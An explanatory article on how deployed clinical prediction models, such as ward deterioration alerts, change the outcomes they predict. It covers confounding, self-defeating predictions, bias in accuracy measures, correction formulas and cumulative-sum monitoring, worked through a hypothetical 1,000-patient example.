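# How Deployed AI Systems Distort the Evidence They Learn From

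## The loop between a deployed model and its own data

A predictive model estimates how likely an event is, such as a patient deteriorating, a borrower defaulting, or someone returning to hospital soon after discharge. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes. Once an organisation starts using the model, people act on its estimates, and their actions change what happens. The organisation's records of cases, predictions, actions and outcomes are called the deployment data. It usually uses them to check whether the model still works and to train the next version. Both uses are difficult because the model helped to produce the data.

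A rain forecast has no effect on the rain, but hospital models are meant to prompt doctors to change the outcome they predict, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued as early as 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the activity it was meant to predict, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) trace a similar view in medicine, that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action", back to 1987. Until recently, the standard theory of machine learning assumed that data came from a source no model could influence.

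### A ward alert in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a hospital alert scores 1,000 ward patients for their risk of deteriorating and flags the 100 with the highest scores. If staff treated nobody, 40 of the 100 flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would deteriorate. But staff treat every flagged patient and no one else. The treatment halves the risk, so 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate.

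| Patients who deteriorate | Flagged (100) | Not flagged (900) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If staff treated nobody | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| With the alert in use | 20 | 18 | 38 |

The alert reduces the number of patients who deteriorate from 58 to 38. But the hospital has records of only the bottom row. An analyst who compares the two groups will find that 20% of treated patients deteriorated, compared with 2% of untreated patients, even though the treatment halved the treated patients' risk.

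The gap of 18 percentage points combines two things. Flagged patients' untreated risk, meaning their probability of deteriorating without the treatment that the alert prompts, was 38 points higher than that of unflagged patients (40% against 2%), and treatment then lowered their risk by 20 points. The hospital's records contain only the combined gap. They would look the same if flagged patients had an untreated risk of 20% and the treatment did nothing, or if they had an untreated risk of 10% and the treatment doubled it.

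Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that forecasts whether ward patients with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond to its alerts with fluids and hydrocortisone. If these prevent the low blood pressure, a useful warning looks like a false alarm.

### The causal terms

Confounding misled the analyst. It distorts an apparent effect when something influences both the action and the outcome. On the ward, the severity of a patient's illness influences both, because sicker patients have higher scores, which trigger treatment, and are also more likely to deteriorate.

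Statisticians describe the missing top row of the table with potential outcomes. Each patient has two, one with treatment and one without, and the causal effect of treatment on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody observes both, so although we can sometimes learn the average effect from data, we generally can't learn the individual effects. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of an imaginary heart transplant in Zeus's family of twenty. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six people and save six others. Similarly, the fall from 40 to 20 on the ward could mean that treatment rescued 20 patients and harmed nobody, or that it rescued 25 and harmed 5.

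Potential outcomes also rest on two conditions, consistency and non-interference, described in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022). Consistency requires "treatment" to mean one well-defined thing, but a real alert may prompt fluids for one patient and a transfer to intensive care for another. Non-interference requires that treating one patient does not affect other patients' outcomes, a condition that can easily fail on a busy ward. If nurses give flagged patients time that they would otherwise have spent on the rest, then some of the 18 deteriorations among unflagged patients are a result of the alert.

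The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish observing an action from carrying it out. P(Y | T = 1) is the probability of outcome Y among those who happened to get treatment T. P(Y | do(T = 1)) is the probability of Y if someone gave everybody the treatment. The methods article *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, though scrubbing off the stains would not change the risk.

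On the ward, P(deteriorates | treated) is 20% and P(deteriorates | untreated) is 2%. If the treatment would also halve the risk for unflagged patients, treating all 1,000 patients would leave 29 deteriorations (2.9%), compared with 58 (5.8%) if staff treated nobody. Treatment therefore appears to raise the risk tenfold in the "seeing" figures, but halves it in the "doing" figures. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines confounding as this mismatch between the two kinds of probability.

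Whether an analyst can get from one to the other depends on how patients came to receive treatment. A policy is a rule, human or automated, for choosing an action in each case. It can involve chance. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a college's admissions policy as a map from each applicant to a probability of selection. The propensity is the probability that the policy in force assigned to a given action in a given case. On the ward, the propensity of treatment is 1 for every flagged patient and 0 for everyone else.

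Two further conditions allow a fair comparison. Exchangeability means that, given what the records contain, treated and untreated cases would have fared alike under the same action. Overlap, also called positivity, means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action. If staff had tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each flagged patient, and had treated 50 of them, both conditions would hold within the flagged group. About 10 of the 50 treated patients and about 20 of the 50 untreated patients would deteriorate, so comparing the two groups would show that treatment halved the risk.

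Under the rule that staff actually follow, overlap fails completely. Patients with the same score always receive the same care, so there are no treated and untreated patients with the same score to compare. Such rules are common. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that offer extra help after discharge to patients who score above 10 on the LACE index, a measure of readmission risk. The usual remedy is to weight each case by its propensity, but this requires some randomness in who gets the help, and a fixed cut-off leaves no randomness.

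When staff sometimes overrule the alert, they restore overlap but put exchangeability in doubt. A nurse may treat an unflagged patient because of a grey complexion or a worried relative, and may record neither reason. Treated and untreated patients with the same score then differ in ways the analyst cannot see. If staff always follow the score, no hidden reason can confound the comparison, but patients with the same score all get the same treatment, so there is no comparison to make. The data offer some evidence of whether overlap holds, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* states that data alone can neither verify nor falsify exchangeability, since no case ever shows both of its potential outcomes.

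### Three questions and one set of records

The ward's deployment data seem to answer three separate questions about flagged patients.

- What happens to them under present practice? One in five deteriorates.
- What would happen to them untreated? Two in five would deteriorate.
- What would happen under another policy, for instance one that flagged 200 patients?

The records contain the answer only to the question about present practice. They do not show the untreated risk of 40%, because staff treated every flagged patient. For the wider policy, suppose that 8 of the 18 deteriorations among unflagged patients occur in the 100 with the next-highest scores. Treatment might reduce the 8 to 4, but it might also do nothing for patients who are less ill, or harm some of them. The records do not show which, because nobody with such a score has ever had the treatment.

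Different people in the hospital need different answers. A manager planning next month's beds wants to know what happens under present practice. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient wants the risk with and without treatment, though van Geloven and colleagues point out that one of the two can be enough, since there is little reason to treat a patient whose untreated risk is very low. A committee choosing the alert's threshold has to compare policies. Problems arise when someone uses the manager's number to make the doctor's decision.

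A risk model fitted to past records supplies the manager's number. Fitting means searching for the function of a patient's recorded features that best matches the recorded outcomes, which occurred under the treatment policy in force at the time. Van Geloven and colleagues call the resulting estimates "risks under current care" and reserve "potential risks" for risks under a hypothetical treatment policy. A larger data set or a more flexible algorithm does not turn the first kind into the second. With a million patients instead of a thousand, the model's estimate for the flagged group would converge on 20%, but the untreated risk would still be 40%.

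### Causal blind spots in model development

These problems can arise before a model is deployed. Doctors were treating patients before anyone built the alert, so developers build models from data that already mix treated and untreated cases. Van Geloven and colleagues examined three common ways of handling the treatment that a model is supposed to inform, and found that each can give users a number they are likely to misread. They call these failures "causal blind spots".

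**Using treatment as a predictor.** PREDICT estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the primary care data of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes medication for blood pressure. Van Geloven and colleagues entered a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic pressure of 120. Her estimated risk was 15%. When they changed only the medication input to "no", the estimate fell to 11%. This is probably because people on the medication had health problems that the model does not include, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension. But a patient could easily conclude that she should stop taking her tablets.

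As in PREDICT, the coefficient on blood-pressure drugs commonly has the opposite sign from the drugs' causal effect, according to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026). Developers can set the coefficient to its causal value, but the model then predicts observed outcomes less well. So the model that best predicts outcomes under current practice can be a poor guide to treatment.

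A treatment variable can mislead for reasons other than confounding. In a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, smokers appeared less likely to die of COVID-19 than non-smokers. The model also adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it may have masked part of the harm. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but policymakers made one anyway, and France came close to leaving smokers out of its shielding policies. Selection can also mislead. Among patients with a heart condition, obesity has appeared to protect against death, possibly because the thinner patients had developed heart disease from other, more dangerous causes.

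**Restricting the data to one treatment group.** A developer who wants untreated risks might keep only the untreated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues return to the woman in the PREDICT example and expect such a model to give her about 11% again, because people who are not on the medication tend to be healthier. On the ward, this approach would leave the 900 unflagged patients and no cases like the flagged ones. A developer might instead keep only treated patients. A systematic review of models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a form of life support that does the work of the heart or lungs, found 58 studies, all of which used only patients who had received it. Eleven stated that their main aim was to help decide whether to start it in new patients, but their data included no one for whom doctors had decided against it.

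**Ignoring treatment.** The remaining option is to leave treatment out of the model, which then predicts risk under current care. The best-known example of the danger is a model of deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia, which its developers hoped would identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk. They had probably done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, which they would have lost if a low score had kept them at home. QRISK3, which general practitioners in the United Kingdom use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a less obvious version of the same fault. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during the follow-up period, so a patient's predicted ten-year risk may be low partly because similar patients in the data started taking the drug.

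Data from randomised trials largely avoid these problems because treatment is assigned by chance, but trials are often small and admit a narrow range of patients. Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers who use other data to state plainly which treatment conditions a prediction assumes, for example "if the individual were not to start the target treatment". Current practice falls short of this. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, does not require developers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow from them, might affect its performance. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* finds that most available models in that field still estimate prognosis under observed care rather than the effects of alternative treatments.

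Some researchers think this criticism goes too far. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reject as "overstated and misleading" an article's claim that non-causal prediction models are futile at best and harmful at worst. They argue that a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, whether or not its predictors are causes. This is a fair defence of a model that nobody uses to choose a treatment, and Balcarcel and colleagues also accept that pure risk assessment may not need causal methods. But it does not apply to the ward alert, whose only function is to trigger treatment.

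### Three routes of distortion

After deployment, a model's own influence reaches the data by three routes. They often operate together, but they do different damage.

**The action changes the outcome.** Treatment reduced deteriorations from 40 to 20, so the recorded outcomes for flagged patients are no longer the ones the alert was built to predict. An action can also make the predicted outcome more likely. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which raises that risk further. They call this an outcome feedback loop and add that it closes only if someone reuses the outcome, for instance to validate or retrain the model. They placed only one of the 24 papers they reviewed on feedback and fairness in this category, but this kind of loop is the central case in medicine.

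**Whether an outcome is recorded depends on the action taken.** Lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant, employers learn the skills only of the people they hire, and police record crime where they patrol. Statisticians call such data selective labels. The ward would have the same problem if deterioration showed up only in a blood test and staff tested only flagged patients. The 18 deteriorations among the other 900 patients would then go unrecorded, and the alert would appear to have missed none.

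*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) considers a rule under which patients are treated (A = 1) whenever their predicted risk R is at or above a threshold C. Treated and untreated patients therefore differ from the start. If the treatment had no effect, the comparison would still be 40% against 2%, and the whole gap would be confounding. In the paper's set-up, treating one patient has no effect on later patients' outcomes, but it can affect their predicted risks and hence their treatment, because the hospital may update the model in the meantime.

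Avoiding one of these distortions can introduce another. Chen and colleagues describe this dilemma in measuring how well a model predicts untreated outcomes. Including all patients introduces what they call outcome bias, because treatment has altered some of the results. Excluding the treated patients removes that bias but introduces selection bias, because the remaining patients are not typical. On the ward, an evaluator can use either all 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have altered outcomes, or a group of 900 that includes none of the high-risk patients.

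### Related problems with other causes

Ordinary drift is change that would have happened without the model, such as an ageing population or better surgery. It can look the same in the data as a successful alert. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites models of kidney injury that were fitted to 2003 admissions to United States veterans' hospitals. The models increasingly overestimated risk through 2012, while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A hospital would see the same pattern if its alert were preventing injuries, so the pattern alone does not identify the cause.

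Gaming is a deliberate response by the people a model scores. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview, knowing that a high readmission score brings extra follow-up care. The exaggeration distorts the model's inputs, whereas on the ward the inputs are truthful and the staff's response alters the outcomes.

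When developers train a language model on synthetic text written by earlier models, errors can build up from one generation to the next even if nobody acts on that text.

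## Predictions that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating prediction prompts action that makes the predicted outcome less likely. The ward alert is designed to produce such predictions, and treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 40 flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. Anyone who compares the alerts with the recorded outcomes will conclude that the alert has become less accurate, and it will look even less accurate if treatment improves. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. When the drugs work, the records show a warning and no infection.

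When a prediction leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, medical researchers often call the treatment a "confounding medical intervention". In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) prefer "interfering", because the prediction influences who gets treatment but has no separate influence on the outcome, so it is not strictly a confounder.

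### How treatment changes each measure of accuracy

Evaluators usually summarise an alert with four proportions. Treatment changes three of them on the ward.

| Measure | If staff treated nobody | With the alert in use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40/100 = 40% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Sensitivity: share of deteriorating patients who had been flagged | 40/58 = 69% | 20/38 = 53% |
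| Specificity: share of patients staying well who had not been flagged | 882/942 = 94% | 882/962 = 92% |
| Negative predictive value: share of unflagged patients who stay well | 882/900 = 98% | 882/900 = 98% |

The positive predictive value halves because it measures only flagged patients, and treatment halves their risk. Sensitivity falls because the 18 patients the alert missed still deteriorate, and they make up a larger share now that fewer patients deteriorate overall. Specificity falls slightly because the 20 patients rescued by treatment are now counted among those who stayed well, as false alarms. The negative predictive value stays the same because it depends only on unflagged patients, whose care has not changed.

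The AUC also falls. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. If the alert only marks patients as flagged or not flagged, and ties count as half, its AUC drops from 0.81 to 0.72. If the treatment prevented every deterioration among flagged patients, the AUC would drop to 0.45, and a good alert would appear to perform worse than chance.

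The alert would also seem to exaggerate risk, since it predicts 40% for a group in which 20% deteriorate. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) describes this apparent overestimation in any model built on untreated patients and later tested on patients receiving effective treatment. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that the more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

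Ansari and colleagues measured how large the illusion can become, using a published early-warning model that runs on electronic health records. They kept the model's predictions and added imaginary treatments to the data. For each flagged patient who had not received the intervention, they recorded one with a chosen probability. If that patient later had the adverse outcome, they erased the outcome with a second probability, representing how often the intervention works. As both probabilities approached one, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. At 0.24, patients with the outcome usually have lower scores than patients without it, because the simulation has erased the outcomes of the high scorers. This is an extreme case, since no real treatment reaches everyone and always works.

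The same distortion can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. Chen and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in which evaluators compute a model's AUC separately for treated and untreated patients and then average the two. They proved that the error depends partly on how closely the model's ranking of patients follows how much treatment benefits them. If a model gives its highest scores to the patients whom treatment helps most, its apparent accuracy falls more, and a worse model can score higher.

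Evaluators can avoid the error by using only the untreated group, but they then discard the data from treated patients. Chen and colleagues keep the treated patients and reweight them. One part of their method uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment. A patient with a 40% risk then counts as 0.4 of a patient who deteriorates and 0.6 of one who stays well. Another part starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and removes the estimated effect of treatment. The method averages the two results.

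Researchers tested the reweighting method in a trial of check-in phone calls among 1,518 patients discharged from Michigan Medicine. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer readmission model from the software company Epic outperformed the LACE index. Evaluators who used only the control group needed more than 1,000 trial patients to have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage, while those who used the reweighting method needed about 200. The method relies on good estimates of untreated risk and treatment effect, and on randomly assigned treatment, which the ward does not have.

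### Deriving a correction

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction for hospitals where doctors choose the treatment. It recovers the accuracy that the alert would have shown if the hospital had not used it. Let D mean that a patient deteriorates, A that the alert flags the patient, and D₀ that the patient would have deteriorated without the model in use. The overall rate of deterioration without the model is a weighted average of the rates for flagged and unflagged patients:

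P(D₀) = P(D₀ | A) × P(A) + P(D₀ | no A) × P(no A)

On the ward, this is 0.058 = 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90. The analyst wants to estimate the 0.40 but knows only how many patients the alert flagged and what happened to them afterwards.

If the model influences care only through its alerts, unflagged patients have the same outcomes with or without it, so P(D₀ | no A) equals the observed P(D | no A), which is 0.02. The negative predictive value then needs no correction.

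Now let CE(M) be the model's causal effect on the overall rate, P(D) − P(D₀). On the ward it is 0.038 − 0.058 = −0.02, or 20 fewer deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Replacing P(D₀) with P(D) − CE(M) and rearranging gives:

P(D₀ | A) = [P(D) − CE(M) − P(D | no A) × P(no A)] / P(A)

Within the brackets, P(D) minus the unflagged patients' share of it leaves the flagged patients' share, which is P(D | A) × P(A). The formula therefore simplifies to:

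**P(D₀ | A) = P(D | A) − CE(M)/P(A)**

With the ward's numbers, the corrected positive predictive value is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40. The correction adds back the 20 deteriorations that the alert prevented, all of them among the 100 flagged patients.

For sensitivity, the analyst starts from the patients whom the alert missed. They are 0.018 of all patients, and dividing by the rate without the model gives the share of deteriorations that the alert would have missed:

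**P(A | D₀) = 1 − P(D | no A) × P(no A) / [P(D) − CE(M)]**

This comes to 1 − 0.018/0.058, or 69%. Without CE(M), the denominator would be 0.038 and the result would be the misleading 53%.

Everything now depends on CE(M), which the hospital cannot observe directly. It could compare today's rate with the rate before the alert arrived, but only if patients, staff and treatments had stayed the same, and hospitals monitor models because these things change. Ansari and colleagues build the figure from the effect of the treatment instead. They sort patients by whether they would receive treatment with the model and without it. Patients who would get the same care either way contribute nothing. Patients who gain treatment because of the model contribute the treatment's effect, and patients who lose it contribute the reverse. When these contributions are added up, the result needs only quantities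 for the patients who received treatment before and after deployment:

CE(M) = (effect among those treated after × share treated after) − (effect among those treated before × share treated before)

Nobody on the ward received the treatment before the alert. Afterwards, 10% of patients did, and it lowered their risk by 20 percentage points on average, so CE(M) = −0.20 × 0.10 − 0 = −0.02.

The corrected figure is the flagged patients' risk under the hospital's earlier practice, which may have included treating some of them. Suppose that before the alert, staff treated 40 typical patients among the 100 whom the alert would have flagged. CE(M) would then be −0.20 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.04 = −0.012, and the corrected predictive value would be 0.20 + 0.12 = 32%. The flagged patients' risk with no treatment at all would still be 40%.

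### Four scenarios of rising difficulty

Ansari and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a model can change treatment.

- **A.** The hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model, as on the ward.
- **B.** The model increases the use of an existing treatment, and everyone who would have received it before still does.
- **C.** The model also leads some patients to lose a treatment they would previously have received.
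- **D.** Something else, such as a new blood test, promotes the same treatment at the same time.

The formula must change in Scenario D because unflagged patients no longer receive the same care as before. Suppose a new blood test leads staff to treat some unflagged ward patients, and deteriorations among them fall from 18 to 12. The combined effect of the alert and the test is then −0.026. The simple formula gives 0.20 + 0.026/0.10 = 46%, which is too high because it adds the six deteriorations prevented among unflagged patients to those prevented in the flagged group. Ansari and colleagues instead take the unflagged patients' rate from records made before deployment. With the old rate of 2%, this gives (0.058 − 0.018)/0.10 = 40%. This method requires the analyst to assume that unflagged patients' underlying risk has not changed since those records were made.

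A simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians tested the equations by gradually increasing the weight that clinicians gave to the alerts. The model did not deteriorate during the simulation. By the time the probability of intervention had risen by 0.16, the observed sensitivity had a relative bias of about 40% and the observed positive predictive value about 65%, so a true predictive value of 50% would appear as roughly 18%. In scenario D, the predictive value was biased even when the alerts had no influence on treatment, because the other promoter was already preventing outcomes. The corrected sensitivity, specificity and predictive value stayed close to their true values in all four scenarios.

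The simulated treatment was extremely strong. It divided the odds of the outcome by about 22,000 for a patient with an average response, so most real treatments would produce smaller biases. The simulated clinicians also gave no weight to information the model lacked, so exchangeability held by construction. The simulation confirms that the algebra works when its assumptions are true, but a hospital still has to judge whether they hold for its patients.

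### Where the correction can fail

Because overlap fails on the ward, the hospital would have to take its estimate of the treatment effect from a trial elsewhere. Hospitals in scenarios B to D have earlier treatment records to learn from. Ansari and colleagues suggest that one estimate may remain usable for years if the effect is stable.

**Exchangeability.** An effect estimated from ordinary records may be wrong because doctors treat patients for unrecorded reasons. If the estimate is off by the same amount before and after deployment, the corrected predictive value is off by that amount times the number of extra treatments per alert. The ward has one extra treatment per alert, so if hidden severity made the treatment seem to lower risk by 12 percentage points instead of 20, the corrected value would be 32% instead of 40%.

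Ansari and colleagues point out that the error nearly vanishes when capacity is fixed. In a hospital whose intensive care unit is always full, a model changes who gets a bed but not how many people do, so there are no extra treatments to multiply by. The weak point is the requirement that the estimate be equally wrong before and after. If beds used to go to patients the nurses worried about and now go to patients with high scores, the hidden reasons for treatment have changed, and so, probably, has the error in the estimated effect.

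**Influence only through alerts.** This assumption can fail if doctors look at the underlying score as well as the alert, or take the absence of an alert as reassurance. It can also fail if nurses busy with flagged patients have less time for the others. If this causes 3 of the 18 deteriorations among unflagged patients, only 15 unflagged patients would have deteriorated without the model. The alert's true sensitivity would then be 40 out of 55, or 73%, but a correction based on the treatment effect alone would still give 69%. In scenarios C and D, the simulated clinicians became less likely to treat patients without an alert. This technically breaks the assumption, but the corrected estimates remained accurate.

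The equations cover a single prediction of a yes-or-no outcome for each patient or hospital stay, so they don't apply to an alert that rescores patients every hour. A patient flagged and treated at noon might have a lower score by two o'clock, and that later score would already include the effect of the treatment prompted by the first.

Ansari and colleagues draw the curve behind the AUC by repeating the calculation at every possible threshold while holding CE(M) fixed. On the ward, this works for a looser threshold. If 8 of the 18 missed deteriorations are among the next 100 patients, an alert that flagged 200 would have an observed predictive value of 28/200, or 14%. The corrected value would be 0.14 + 0.02/0.20 = 24%, which matches the 48 of those 200 patients who would deteriorate untreated.

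The formula can give too high a figure at a stricter threshold. Suppose that 24 of the 40 untreated deteriorations would occur among the 50 highest-scoring patients, and treatment reduces these to 12. The formula gives 12/50 + 0.02/0.05 = 64%, but the true figure is 48%. The error arises because the formula counts all 20 rescues as if they occurred among those 50 patients, when 8 of those rescues were among the other flagged patients. Ansari and colleagues report that their estimated curves followed the true ones but were least stable at high thresholds, which they attribute to the small number of alerts there.

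### Adding treatment as a predictor

Lenert and colleagues recommended building interventions into prognostic models, which means giving the model a record of who received treatment. Successful treatment would then no longer look like a decline in the model's performance. This can work if exchangeability and overlap hold.

Ordinary prediction models rarely meet these conditions, according to Ansari and colleagues. Developers choose predictors that forecast the outcome, and these may not include everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The treatment variable then stands in for whatever made doctors worry, as blood-pressure medication did in PREDICT. On the ward, a model with treatment as its only predictor would estimate a 2% risk for a flagged patient left untreated, when the real risk is 40%.

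Such a variable can even make the apparent decay worse. If doctors used to treat only the sickest patients, the model learns to associate treatment with higher risk. When alerts later lead doctors to treat more patients, the model predicts a higher risk for the newly treated patients even though treatment has lowered their actual risk, so the gap between prediction and outcome widens.

Another difficulty is that the model scores patients before staff decide on treatment, so someone has to enter an assumed value for treatment. Entering "no treatment" gives the untreated risk only if the model has learned the treatment's causal effect.

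### Monitoring for change with cumulative sums

A hospital may not need an exact accuracy figure if it can quickly detect that something has gone wrong. Factories have long used the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, for this purpose. The chart adds up small departures from expected performance, so random ones tend to cancel while a lasting change accumulates. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare.

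Suppose the hospital expects 40% of flagged patients to deteriorate if untreated. The chart adds 0.4 for every flagged patient who stays well and subtracts 0.6 for every one who deteriorates. At a rate of 40%, the average change is zero. If the rate fell to 30%, the total would rise by an average of 0.1 per flagged patient, or about 10 points after 100 patients. But when staff treat everyone flagged, the observed rate is 20% and the total rises by an average of 0.2 per patient, even though the alert works as well as before.

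Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, avoid this by monitoring only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment has not altered. These patients are mostly low-risk, so their overall error rate would be misleading. The chart instead tests whether the relationship between predicted risk and outcome has changed since a baseline period. For example, if 10% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 10% used to deteriorate, the chart checks whether 10% still do. The method requires one of two assumptions.

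One option is to assume that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk, and perhaps the same other recorded features, are exchangeable. This holds if doctors decide using only the score and chance. The other option allows hidden reasons for treatment but assumes that the bias they cause stays constant. Suppose that 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% would deteriorate without treatment. Nurses treat the ones who look worst, and only 30% of the rest deteriorate. If the ten-point gap never changes, a fall from 30% to 20% among untreated patients means that the whole group's risk without treatment has also fallen by ten points. But if nurses get better at spotting the sickest patients, the gap widens, and the same fall can occur with no change in the model's accuracy.

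Clinicians' trust in the model affects how well the chart detects decay. The researchers simulated clinicians with low, medium and high trust, and made the model decay most for patients with the highest predicted risk. Clinicians with high trust treated most of those patients, which left few untreated cases where the decay was worst, so the alarm came later. A rival chart weighted each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated. A patient with a 2% chance of going untreated therefore counts as 50 patients, and a handful of cases can dominate the total. This chart had no power in the high-trust setting, even though it used the true probabilities.

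On the hypothetical ward, a chart of untreated patients would contain no high scores, so those scores could become meaningless without triggering an alarm. An earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), says the method is most powerful when treatment does not mask the areas of major decay.

Clinicians' trust in a system can also change over time. Feng and colleagues cite TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced in-hospital deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so a hospital cannot assume that the propensities it estimated in the first month will still apply in the second year.

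In *Designing monitoring strategies*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare charts for monitoring a model that predicts a patient's readmission with and without a follow-up appointment. Each chart tracks a different standard, and the assumptions behind the charts depend on whether clinicians choose who gets the appointment or patients are assigned at random.

| What the chart tracks | Assumptions if clinicians decide | Assumptions if chance decides |
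|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Exchangeability and overlap | Overlap |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | Exchangeability and overlap | Overlap |
| Overconfident predictions in any subgroup | Exchangeability | None beyond random assignment |

When clinicians choose the treatment, the charts of predictive values also need a preliminary period in which the hospital learns the propensities. The chart of overconfident predictions does not need this period, because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may come from a very small subgroup or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

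Feng and colleagues tested the charts in twelve simulated settings with a sudden loss of accuracy. A naive chart that ignored treatment gave the fastest alarm when accuracy fell for all patients, because the predictive value had already dropped at deployment, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. The chart of overconfident predictions was consistently the most powerful of those that accounted for treatment. Assigning appointments at random helped only when accuracy fell for patients who received them. It slowed detection when accuracy fell for patients without appointments, because it left fewer of them to observe.

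These charts correct the negative predictive value, although Ansari and colleagues found that it needs no correction. They differ because Feng and colleagues want the value under one specified treatment, while Ansari and colleagues want it under the care given before the model. Suppose nurses treat 50 unflagged patients who look ill. The 850 left untreated are healthier than the unflagged group as a whole, so for Feng and colleagues' purpose, their outcomes make the absence of an alert look more reassuring than it is. Ansari and colleagues don't need to correct for this, because nurses would have treated the same 50 patients before the model.

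Ansari and colleagues also object that a CUSUM alarm shows that performance has changed but not by how much. A hospital choosing a new threshold needs the size of the change.

### Telling drift from success

Suppose the ward's positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%. The drop could have several causes, and data on unflagged patients could help distinguish some of them. Only the first row of the table below assumes that the treatment works.

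| What happened | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment halves flagged patients' risk | 20 | 18 | 98% |
| The alert ranks patients less well | 20 | 38 | 96% |
| All patients become healthier | 20 | 9 | 99% |
| Only high-risk patients become healthier | 20 | 18 | 98% |

A change in the negative predictive value suggests that something besides the treatment is having an effect. But a stable value does not prove that the alert worked. If surgeons began keeping their frailest patients in intensive care for longer, high-risk patients might reach the ward in better condition, and the records would look the same as if the alert had succeeded.

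Counting how many patients deteriorate over time is also not enough to establish whether a model is accurate. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes can improve because of the season or unrelated changes in care, and can fail to improve under an accurate model because clinicians distrust it or have no effective treatment.

In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) describe this ambiguity at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where they tracked LACE+, an extended version of the LACE index, from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year. A fall could mean that care had improved or that LACE+ had begun to overestimate risk. Vanderbilt used LACE+ to compare quality of care, so even if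 care did improve, the model may not have been the cause.

The apparent decline of a second Vanderbilt model was easier to explain. The model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts, and in February 2021 the number of patients staff would need to screen to find one case jumped from a median of 19 to 136. The hospital had just begun applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original kinds of patients, the number was still 22. Checking a stable subgroup can therefore rule out some false explanations, but Davis and colleagues list separating drift from a model's own effect as an unsolved problem.

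An alarm from a CUSUM chart also doesn't identify the cause. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues used a chart to monitor a model of nausea after surgery, using records from the University of California, San Francisco, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. They suggest that possible causes were the hospital's changes to anti-nausea medication, the different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of COVID-19 itself.

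Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If apparent accuracy falls most on wards where staff act on nearly every alert, it becomes more plausible that their actions are preventing the outcomes the model predicts, and the hospital may have reason to use the model more widely instead of abandoning it. The comparison may still be confounded, since wards that follow alerts closely may differ in other ways. A harmful model can also remain accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* notes that a loss of discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, may indicate that deployment has helped.

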